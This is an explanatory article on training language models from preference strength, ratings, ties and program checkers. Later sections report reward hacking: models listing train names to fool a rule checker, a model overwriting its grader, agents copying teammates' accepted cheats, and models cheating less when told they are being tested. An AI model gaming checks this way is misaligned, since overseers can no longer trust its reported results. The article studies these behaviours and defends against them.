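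Real prices are less accurate than that. Annotators agreed about 67% of the time on a small set of pairs that several of them judged, and every other pair had only one annotator. Annotators can also price only the differences they notice. Someone who misses the error in the notice period in the landlord's warm letter may offer a lot of money for that letter, and the label then records a strong preference for the wrong answer.

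### What training on prices achieved

The cleanest of the three experiments used two models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for annotators to say which model they preferred overall. CDPO favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, where CDPO was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%. These figures add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as right when an annotator was indifferent. Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded the one that looked promising, which makes the size of the advantage less trustworthy.

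One simulation used a reward model as the annotator. CDPO learned from the exact gap between two scores, and DPO only from which score was higher. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, CDPO reached an average reward 50% higher than DPO's, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO after 14,000. The simulated score gaps contained no noise, so the result shows how much strength labels could help at best.

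The last experiment trained the same Mistral model on the prices people gave. The figures in every row but the last show how often each trained model ranked a held-out pair the way the annotator did.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by stated price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
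| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory, since CDPO lost accuracy on style and gained some on substance. But both methods did worse than chance on the pairs that differed in substance, and both lost more than 90% of their Arena-Hard contests against GPT-4. The results also depended heavily on β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With β at a tenth of the value used for the table, CDPO ranked 65% of all pairs correctly and DPO 50%, while at two and a half times that value both ranked only 34% correctly.

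The payments were also hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which the amounts people said they would pay did not differ greatly from what they actually paid, but those studies concerned other goods, and few people have experience paying for a better paragraph. The experiments make a reasonable case for collecting strength labels on a trial basis, particularly because the labels add so little time, but they don't show how much the labels would improve a large, well-trained model.

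### Rating or approving one answer at a time

A rating records how good an answer is on its own. If both landlord's letters get 2 out of 7, the ratings show that neither is good enough to send. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) rescaled ratings like these to run from 0 to 1 and trained a reward model to predict each answer's rating directly, using squared error as the loss.

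NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets use several scales at once. In the first two, from 2023 and 2024, annotators scored every answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, so a fluent letter with a legal error can score high on coherence and low on correctness. NVIDIA later added comparisons with a strength *m* from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better), and multiplied the Bradley-Terry loss by it:

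$$-m \log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

A "much better" pair therefore counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one, although no annotator said it was three times as important. Whitfill and Slocum object to rating scales in general for the same reason. The numbers on a scale are labels for ordered categories, and the theorem's problem returns unless a step is worth the same on every prompt.

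Simpler still is to ask whether a single answer is acceptable. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), introduced in 2024, trains a policy on answers that annotators have marked good or bad, with no need for two answers to the same prompt. It takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. KTO gives each answer a score *s*, which is β times the same log ratio that DPO uses. The reference point *z* is the average of this score over the policy's own answers. The loss is

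$$\begin{cases} \lambda_{\text{good}}\,\big(1 - \sigma(s - z)\big) & \text{if the annotator marked the answer good} \\ \lambda_{\text{bad}}\,\big(1 - \sigma(z - s)\big) & \text{if the annotator marked it bad} \end{cases}$$

Training therefore pushes good answers above the reference point and bad ones below it. A developer can adjust the two weights λ to compensate when one kind of mark is much more common than the other.

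KTO also treats surprising labels differently from DPO. Its push on an answer is strongest when *s* is close to *z* and weakens as *s* moves away in either direction. If a good answer lies 4 points below the reference point, the push is only 7% of its maximum, whereas DPO pushes at almost full strength when it has a pair wrong by 4 points. This protects KTO from careless marks but also makes it learn slowly from a correct mark that the policy strongly contradicts. Approval data also records only whether an answer is good or bad, not by how much, so a dangerous answer and a dull one can get the same mark.

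### When ratings and comparisons disagree

If ratings and comparisons measured the same thing, they would favor the same answer. Bansal and colleagues collected both for 500 pairs of answers and found that they disagreed on 59%. In 45% of pairs, though, one format merely gave a tie where the other gave a winner, which happens easily on a seven-point scale when about 80% of ratings are above 4. The two formats gave opposite winners in only 14% of pairs, or about a third of the pairs for which both gave a winner.

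The 59% includes ordinary disagreement between people, because thirteen crowdworkers gave the ratings and a different thirteen made the comparisons. So the figure also doesn't show that people contradict themselves, though later papers have cited it as evidence that they do. Bansal and colleagues also had annotators rate both answers side by side, and the winners differed from those implied by separate ratings in 58% of pairs. Both sets of judgments were ratings, so this difference can't come simply from asking for a number instead of a choice.

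The evaluation format also affected which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, using labels from GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people evaluated the results by comparison, the comparison-trained model improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people evaluated by rating, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points, respectively. A developer who tests with the format used for training may therefore overestimate the benefit.

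In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same experts give both ratings and comparisons, so that differences between people would not be mistaken for differences between formats. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts and 50 paintings in each of three genres, on five qualities such as composition and brush technique. They gave 3,750 ratings from 1 to 5 and made 45,900 comparisons. Kendall's *W*, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the ratings. Agreement remained higher for comparisons when the researchers equalised the number of judgments. Part of this advantage may come from the short rating scale, since five levels cannot separate 50 paintings.

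These figures describe agreement between experts, but a single annotator can be inconsistent even within one format. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined cases where a person rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once. One annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another. The study attributes 57% of such inconsistencies to content that gave people no basis for a stable opinion, and 32% to questions on which several reasonable standards conflict. Only 9% looked like confusion about the task, so clearer instructions would probably fix few of them.

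Better scale design can fix some of the other problems. Zhao and colleagues used comparisons to rank the paintings, then anchored the scale to paintings whose ratings the experts closely agreed on. With these anchors, the scores from two statistical methods differed by an average of 0.16 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.28 without them. A labelling project for language models could similarly show annotators a few reference answers with agreed scores, and repeat some items to measure how consistent each annotator is.

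### Strength from timing and from larger choices

People usually decide faster when one option is much better, so the time a choice takes also contains information about strength. The drift-diffusion model, a standard model of choice in psychology, describes a decision as evidence that accumulates with random fluctuations until it reaches a boundary, at +*b* for answer A or −*b* for answer B. The evidence drifts at an average speed *v*, the difference in value between the answers. It follows that

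$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2bv}}, \qquad \text{average time} = \frac{b \tanh(bv)}{v}$$

The choice probabilities again follow the Bradley-Terry model. With *b* = 1, A wins 98% of the time when the difference is 2 and more than 99.9% of the time when it is 4. Telling these cases apart from the choices alone would take many comparisons, but the average decision takes 0.48 units of time in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

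*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this relationship to estimate the average strength of preference among anonymous people whose preferences differ, even if each person makes only one choice. The method weights each choice by a function of its response time, with very fast choices counting most, and estimates the unknown boundary from the same data. On simulated choices and on real choices between sums of money at different dates, it did about as well as a method that was given the boundary. A method that used only the choices stayed biased no matter how much data it was given.

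Choosing between two sums of money involves almost no reading, whereas an annotator comparing two long letters spends most of the time reading. The drift-diffusion model can account for time not spent deciding, but the estimate also assumes that everyone has the same boundary, so a cautious annotator could look indifferent. Standard preference datasets for language models don't include response times. Logging them takes almost no effort, so a developer could collect them now and test later whether they predict stated preference strength.

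Another option is to offer annotators more than two answers. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, train directly on an annotator's choice of the best answer or ranking of the top few. One version of their method models the choice with the same formula that Jeon and colleagues use in their model of feedback. For a ranking, it applies the formula again to the remaining answers after each pick. Their approach outperformed the pairwise baselines they tested on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. But each ranking covers only one prompt. The two developers who disagreed about the medical correction would rank any set of answers to the same prompt identically, so the impossibility theorem applies to rankings too.

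Many pipelines reduce these larger choices to pairs by drawing *N* answers from a model and pairing the best with one of the others. It is tempting to think that a larger *N* records a stronger preference. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out which scores a reward model learns from such data. If the rejected answer is an independent draw from the same model and no single answer is very common, their result implies that the gap between two answers is approximately

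$$(N-1)\,\ln\frac{F_1}{F_2}$$

where *F* is the share of the model's answers that are no better than the one in question. Between an answer at the 90th percentile and one at the 50th, the gap is 0.59 when *N* is 2 and 4.1 when *N* is 8. The order is correct, but the size of the gap depends on how many answers the developer drew and how many fall between the two. It doesn't depend on how much anyone values the difference.

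A larger *N* makes each comparison clearer, but it also concentrates the chosen answers near the top, leaving fewer comparisons among middling ones. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large *N* when labels are scarce and a small one when generating answers is the main cost.

### Learning from ties

Sometimes neither answer is better, and developers have usually discarded these cases. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) notes that the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs with similar answers before running DPO. In its translation and summarisation experiments, adding ties to the training data made the results of ordinary DPO worse, but not those of DPO versions that explicitly model the probability of a tie.

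Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, found a different use for ties. They divide an answer's features into real ones, which make it better, and spurious ones, which only accompany better answers in the training data. In the landlord's letter, correctness would be a real feature and warmth a spurious one. They prove that, for a simplified policy that changes only slightly in training, DPO generally puts weight on spurious features if preferred answers have more of them on average, or if the spurious features correlate with the real ones. These two effects can cancel, as they do when choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and depend only on real quality. When they don't cancel, more data of the same kind doesn't change the weight on spurious features.

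Their remedy, tie training, adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features, and picks the "winner" of each at random. The DPO loss stays the same. If *m* is the score gap between the tied answers, the average loss over the two possible labels is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(m) + \log \sigma(-m)\big]$$

which is lowest when *m* is zero. Suppose the model scores a warm letter 2 points above an equally correct stiff one. When the random label favours the warm letter, the push to widen the gap has a strength of 0.12, and when it favours the stiff letter, the push to close the gap has a strength of 0.88. Over many ties the weight on warmth shrinks. The weight on correctness has no effect on the gap, because the letters are equally correct, so the ties leave it alone.

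Moya and colleagues tested this on a small language model that recommended one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Details such as the building's age and the size of the lobby were irrelevant, but they correlated with quality in the training data. The researchers tested the model with that correlation kept, removed or reversed.

| Training data | Correlation kept | Removed | Reversed |
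|---|---|---|---|
| Clear preferences only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Clear preferences and ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The extra data probably doesn't explain the gain from training with ties. When the ties were between hotels that differed little in the irrelevant details, the same amount of data raised accuracy on the reversed test only to 77%.

Developers may not need many ties if they choose them well. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) first train a model on clear preferences, then pick the ties whose two answers it scores most differently, since those expose the features it wrongly relies on. In a similar hotel test, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy with the correlation reversed, against 74.6% for 500 random ones. In a second task, where the safer answer was always better but usually also had more emojis in training, selected ties gave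 68.4% and random ones 59.3%.

In all these tests, the researchers controlled the irrelevant features and could construct the ties. With real answers, somebody has to judge that two are equally good, and a mistake does harm. If an annotator who hasn't checked the notice period marks the landlord's two letters as a tie, training pushes a model that rightly prefers the stiff, correct letter to score the two equally. The model then puts less weight on correctness and more on warmth.

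## Tasks whose answers a program can check

An annotator who overlooks the wrong notice period in the landlord's letter will misjudge the letter whether they compare, price or rate it. For some tasks, a program can find the error. Given the date of the letter and the legal notice period, it can calculate the earliest date the tenant can be required to leave and compare it with the move-out date in the letter. A checker is a program or procedure that decides whether an answer passes a fixed test. A verifiable reward is one that comes from a checker rather than from a learned model of human taste.

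*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, traces the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" to Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024. DeepSeek-R1 popularised the approach in 2025, and most open reasoning models now depend on it. Developers first used it for mathematics and programming. It also suits agents, models that act through software tools, because a program can inspect the results of their actions. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* gives two examples of such checks, comparing each tool call with the state of the environment and testing whether the agent completed the task.

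### Producing the data

A developer first chooses tasks whose results a program can check, and pairs each one with a reference such as an answer key, a set of tests or a formal statement. The references need checking too. Gupta and Joshi cite errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used programming benchmark, and annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database-query tasks.

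The developer then writes the checker. The common types make different mistakes.

| Checker | What it does | A typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | Extracts the final answer and compares it with the key | Rejects 0.5 because the key has 1/2 |
| Unit tests | Runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs | Passes a program that fails on other inputs |
| Format rules | Tests length, required fields or another surface property | Passes a well-formatted wrong answer |
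| Formal proof | Tests every step of a proof written in a formal language | Passes a valid proof of the wrong statement |

To find out how often the checker is wrong, the developer marks a sample of the policy's answers by hand. The false-pass rate is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and the false-failure rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. If the errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, the gap between the average reward for a correct answer and for a wrong one is

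$$J = 1 - \text{false-pass rate} - \text{false-failure rate}$$

A checker's *J* is the share of correct answers it passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes, so a perfect checker scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and passed no wrong ones, for a *J* of 0.90. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones, for a *J* of 0.50.

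*J* does not show how much harm false passes do on hard tasks. Suppose the policy solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, and the checker passes 5% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 90 correct answers and 495 wrong ones pass, so 85% of the rewards go to wrong answers. The hand-marked sample therefore needs many wrong answers. Even if the sample contains 300 and the checker rejects them all, its false-pass rate could still be as high as 1%.

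Audits of existing checkers have found that they often reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. Rule-based answer checkers mostly make the first error. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, and most of these had failed because of language, formatting or notation. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten but equivalent answers. Unit tests more often accept wrong answers. An automated attacker that was allowed to retry got a repair known to be wrong past the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. But when language models wrote the tests, 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected the correct repair.

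### Learning from a group of answers

DeepSeek-R1 used an algorithm called group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt. The policy writes a group of answers, the checker gives each a reward *r* of 1 or 0, and each answer receives an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s + \epsilon}$$

Here *m* is the group's average reward, *s* is the standard deviation of its rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two answers out of eight pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing answer has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the two passing answers more likely and those of the other six less likely, in proportion to these advantages. If only one answer passes, its advantage is 2.65.

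If all eight answers in a group pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The policy learns nothing from such a group, although generating it takes as much compute as any other. When a policy solves a problem half the time, fewer than 1% of groups of eight all pass or all fail. The figure rises to 43% at a success rate of 90%, and to 92% at a success rate of 99% or 1%.

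Developers filter tasks by difficulty. They run the starting policy several times on each task and drop the tasks it always or never solves. A useful task can become too easy as the policy improves, so some methods also discard a group of attempts at the same task during training if they all get the same reward.

Filtering also helps with false passes. When a problem is far too hard for the policy, the only answer in the group that passes may be a wrong one. That answer then gets an advantage of 2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight.

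### What a pass establishes

In the landlord's letter example, the checker would fail the warm letter and pass the stiff one, whatever anyone thought of the tone. The label provides at most one bit per attempt, but in Coyne's terms it is evidence about a fact. It does not depend on taste, or on an annotator's authority or agreement with the designers.

But the checker would also pass a letter that gives the right date and insults the tenant, or one from a landlord who is evicting the tenant for complaining about a broken boiler. It checks tone, harm or intent only if somebody writes a test for them, and most claims in ordinary prose have no simple test even for truth.

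Formal proof is the most reliable kind of check. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

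Certifying the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis involved four checks. The formal statement of the hypothesis had to be right, the code had to compile, the theorem proved had to be identical to that statement, and the proof had to be valid. Software did the last three. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools compared the theorem with the statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of these checkers took less than 28 minutes. Software could not establish that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, so the certification relied on experts in number theory and Lean, who had vetted the statement when it became part of Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library.

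It is easy to state a theorem incorrectly. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's last theorem that looks right: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ*. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so the statement fails when *a*, *b* and *c* are all zero. Xena also examined 290 results that OpenAI had released with Lean code in October 2026. For about 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

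In training, a policy that attempts the faulty version of Fermat's theorem never earns a reward. If a mistake instead makes a statement trivially true, an empty proof earns a reward every time. An audit cited by Gupta and Joshi found both kinds of mistake in benchmarks of formal proofs. A developer who has a model translate thousands of problems into Lean should therefore have people check a sample of the translations, even though Lean checks the proofs.

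The proof checker can also contain bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how AI agents became effective at finding bugs in Lean's checker. Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers, including one with a formal proof of its consistency. The creator of that checker had not seen any AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked to (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). For now, an error in the statement being proved is the more likely problem.

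Most checkers used in training test only the final answer, so they can reward a correct result reached by bad reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured whether a model's written reasoning affected its answer and whether the reasoning was sufficient to reach it. On some tasks, both measures fell during training. On the hardest problems in a competition mathematics set, the first rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and the second from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. Training seems to improve reasoning when getting the right answer depends on it.

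### Whether the training adds ability

Higher scores after training do not prove that the model learned from correct answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. One reward was random, another went only to answers that matched a known wrong answer, and a third went to any answer that put something in the required box.

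| Reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| Particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Correct format only | 13.8 |

The same rewards barely improved Llama and OLMo models, and made some of them worse. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data cutoff, rewards other than the correct one raised the Qwen model's score by at most 4.5 points.

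Shao and colleagues suggest that training amplified a useful behavior the Qwen model already had. Before training, the model wrote out its reasoning as computer code, without running it, in 65% of its answers. Those answers were correct 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Training with any of the uninformative rewards raised the share of answers that used code to about 90% or more.

Random rewards should not favour any behaviour on average, so something else must favour the habit. The revised version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping, a rule in GRPO that stops an update once a token's probability has changed by more than a set proportion. With a limit of 20%, the rule can stop a token that starts at a probability of 0.9 from falling below 0.72, but it can't stop the token from rising, because the upper limit would be 1.08 and a probability can't exceed 1.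 Random updates therefore tend to make likely tokens even more likely.

Other researchers dispute this account. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) points to contamination: the test problems were probably in the model's pretraining data. Given 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On problems that could not have been in that data, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. There is less dispute that anyone testing a new checker should also train with random rewards, use more than one family of models, and evaluate on problems newer than the models.

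Researchers also debate how much models can learn even from correct rewards. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after training, allowing many attempts at each problem. The trained models were more likely to succeed in a few attempts, but with many attempts the original models solved a wider range of problems. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If training shifts probability from that rare solution to methods that work on easier problems, average accuracy improves, but the model becomes unlikely to solve the hard problem even with many attempts.

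This fits the finding by Morris and colleagues that a 26-byte update was enough to produce most of the improvement on school mathematics. But both results come from short training runs on open models that are small by current standards. AI systems have since proved theorems that had no proof in any training text, so they are not limited to recalling solutions. It is still unclear how much of that ability comes from verifiable rewards and how much from larger models and longer searches.

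### When the policy learns to fool the checker

Models can learn well even when the checker makes many random errors. In one experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% without the errors. However, a Llama model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

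Errors that the policy can trigger are much more dangerous. When a checker wrongly passed any answer containing a particular word, the policy learned to include the word, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. This is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend and would reject. When the same kind of flaw worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

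*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler case in logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes a set of trains, some heading east and some west, and the model must give a rule that separates them, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The checker tested only whether an answer put every train in the right group. Some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead of giving a rule, and the checker accepted these lists.

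To detect shortcut answers that list names instead of stating a rule, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and applied each answer again. Only a real rule still works after the names change. GPT-5 and Olmo 3 models, which had trained on verifiable rewards, produced shortcuts, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral models produced none. GPT-5-mini produced no shortcuts at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the middle one and 84 at the highest.

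These model families differ in many ways besides their rewards, so the comparison alone does not show what caused the shortcuts. Helff and colleagues provide better evidence from a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of the same model, one with the original checker and one with a checker that renamed the objects first. Partway through training, the first copy's reward diverged from its performance on renamed puzzles, while the second copy's did not. The experiment covers only one kind of puzzle, but it isolates the checker as the cause.

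Replacing rules with a more flexible checker can introduce new weaknesses. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) trained language models to recognise correct answers that simple rules would reject. Training made these checkers much more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but when one of them supplied the rewards, the policy eventually learned to fool it. The training reward rose sharply, but an independent assessment by GPT-4o showed no matching improvement. A checker's accuracy before policy training is therefore weak evidence of how well it will judge the answers the policy later learns to write.

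### How cheating spreads

Cheating can pass from one model to another through training data. In work that Gupta and Joshi review, six models first learned to imitate another model's solutions, only 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, two of the six had begun reward hacking, and their real performance collapsed.

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) cites Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. If that result holds widely, a faulty checker that lets a model cheat on programming exercises can also affect how the model behaves in work unrelated to programming.

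Agents can pick up cheating from each other without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models. Agents worked on programming problems with a defective test and could see their teammates' submissions. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only legitimate work, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026).

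Having an AI reviewer reject a cheat gave little protection, as 34% of agents still cheated afterwards. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on new problems, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Catching a cheat is therefore not enough if it stays in a record that other agents read or in data that later models train on.

In most of these experiments, researchers planted the first violation deliberately, and the models differed greatly. Newsroom America reported that Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's successful cheat in 84 trials and spotted the faulty test every time. The technology site tbreak describes a separate case in which a flaw in an automatic grader spread through a group of agents' shared library. About 24% of the agents objected by auditing the fake proofs or warning others, but they could not stop the spread because they had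 no means of enforcement. The strength of this effect is less certain outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses real cases from 2026 and notes that the agents who found a shared message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

### Making checkers harder to fool

The simplest defence is to hide the tests that determine the policy's reward, so that it cannot write a program that merely returns the expected outputs. Renaming the trains works similarly, because the policy does not have the new names in advance. The policy must also be unable to alter the tests. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a small model could overwrite the program that graded it, and eventually did so in 99.9% of its attempts.

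Developers can also attack their own checkers before training starts. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studied which known weaknesses of AI judges a policy exploits, so that developers can screen a judge before using it. One automated procedure fixed 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60, and a project that strengthened the graders for agent tasks cut successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the rate of honest success. Such audits cover only the weaknesses that someone thinks to look for, so developers also need to compare rewards with a more trusted check during training. In one experiment, taking the rewards from the trusted check at every tenth step turned a lasting stall into slower learning. Preventing collapse required the trusted check at every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the pattern that fooled the ordinary checker.

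Another option is to penalize cheating. In the experiment with the overwritten grader, researchers identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied shortcuts, and reduced the advantage of answers that showed it. Cheating fell from 99.9% to 24.9% of attempts, and the share of problems really solved rose from 1.2% to 12%. But a penalty can miss cheating that looks legitimate. Some of the GPT-5 answers that Helff and colleagues examined disguised the list of names as a general rule, so a penalty based only on detecting plain lists would have missed them.

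Instructions are easy to change, but a plain prohibition does not reliably prevent cheating. Vaid's agents had instructions not to get around the defective test, and they could report it instead. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a small, tentative study, added one sentence to a task, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With that sentence, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% of attempts to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

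That difference makes the encouraging results for the newest models harder to interpret. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a December 2026 test in which the security company Gray Swan ran each model five times through variants of 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, according to InternetUA. These gaps suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. But a model that cheats less when it knows it is being tested may also cheat less when it only suspects it, and its score would then understate how often it cheats in ordinary work.

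## Tests of factual truth and stated confidence

A program can calculate the earliest move-out date for the landlord's letter, but it can't use a formula to check a page of advice on tenants' rights. Each statement on the page has to be checked for truth. Language models that can search for evidence now do much of this checking, so developers can use truth as a training label for ordinary prose. They can also reward a model for responding "I don't know" when it lacks the answer, or for giving an accurate probability that its answer is right.

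### Checking prose one claim at a time

FactScore, SAFE and VeriScore, automatic methods published in 2023 and 2024, check each claim in a reply separately, because one true-or-false mark for the whole reply would hide which parts were wrong. As *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes, a model first splits the reply into atomic claims, which are short statements such as "a landlord's notice to a tenant must be in writing". A search engine or retrieval system then finds documents about each claim, and a model reads them to decide whether the claim is true.

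The documents may support a claim, contradict it, or do neither, and the developer must choose how to score claims in the last group. Counting them as false teaches the policy to avoid true but obscure facts, while ignoring them lets the policy fill its answers with claims that can't be checked against the documents.

The next step is to turn the marks into one score. If the evidence supports seven of a long reply's ten claims, its precision is 70%. But a reply that says only "the notice must be in writing" has a precision of 100%, and *Learning to Reason for Factuality* notes that a policy can exploit this by giving less detail. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore also measures coverage, the share of relevant facts that an answer includes. If a good reply would contain 12 facts, including all seven of the long reply's supported claims, the long reply's coverage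 is 58% and the short one's is 8%. The harmonic mean, a common way to combine precision and coverage, is 0.64 for the long reply and 0.15 for the short one.

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues replaced human preference labels with truth scores. They sampled several answers to each prompt from a model, scored the claims in each answer, and used DPO to train the model to prefer the more accurate answer in each pair. This requires no annotators, but reducing the scores to pairs discards information about which claims were false.

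Later methods use the score itself as a reward. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes two of them. One combines the VeriScore result with terms for detail and relevance, so very short or off-topic answers earn less reward. The other gives the whole answer a single pass or fail after a retrieval check, which is simpler but treats an answer with one error the same as an answer with ten.

Both are slow. If a policy writes eight answers to a prompt and each contains 20 claims, the checker has to research 160 claims before one update. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* avoids searches during training by using a checklist of facts prepared in advance and a reward model that scores truthfulness. The checklist contains verified facts that the base model could already express, so the method mainly trains a policy to use existing knowledge. It also reintroduces a learned reward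 model, which the policy may learn to exploit.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

If a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, "I don't know" always scores 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, so guessing is always the better strategy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is why models still hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods with confidence, despite much work to stop them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Developers choose between models partly by such scores, so the incentive affects models even when the training reward is different.

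The errors start in pretraining, before any grading. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model that has seen one only once has little basis for getting it right. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain on those questions, but right-or-wrong grading pushes it to guess.

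The remedy is to charge for mistakes, as some school examinations do. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, answering pays when

$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence *t*, the developer sets the right-hand side equal to *t* and solves for the penalty:

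$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

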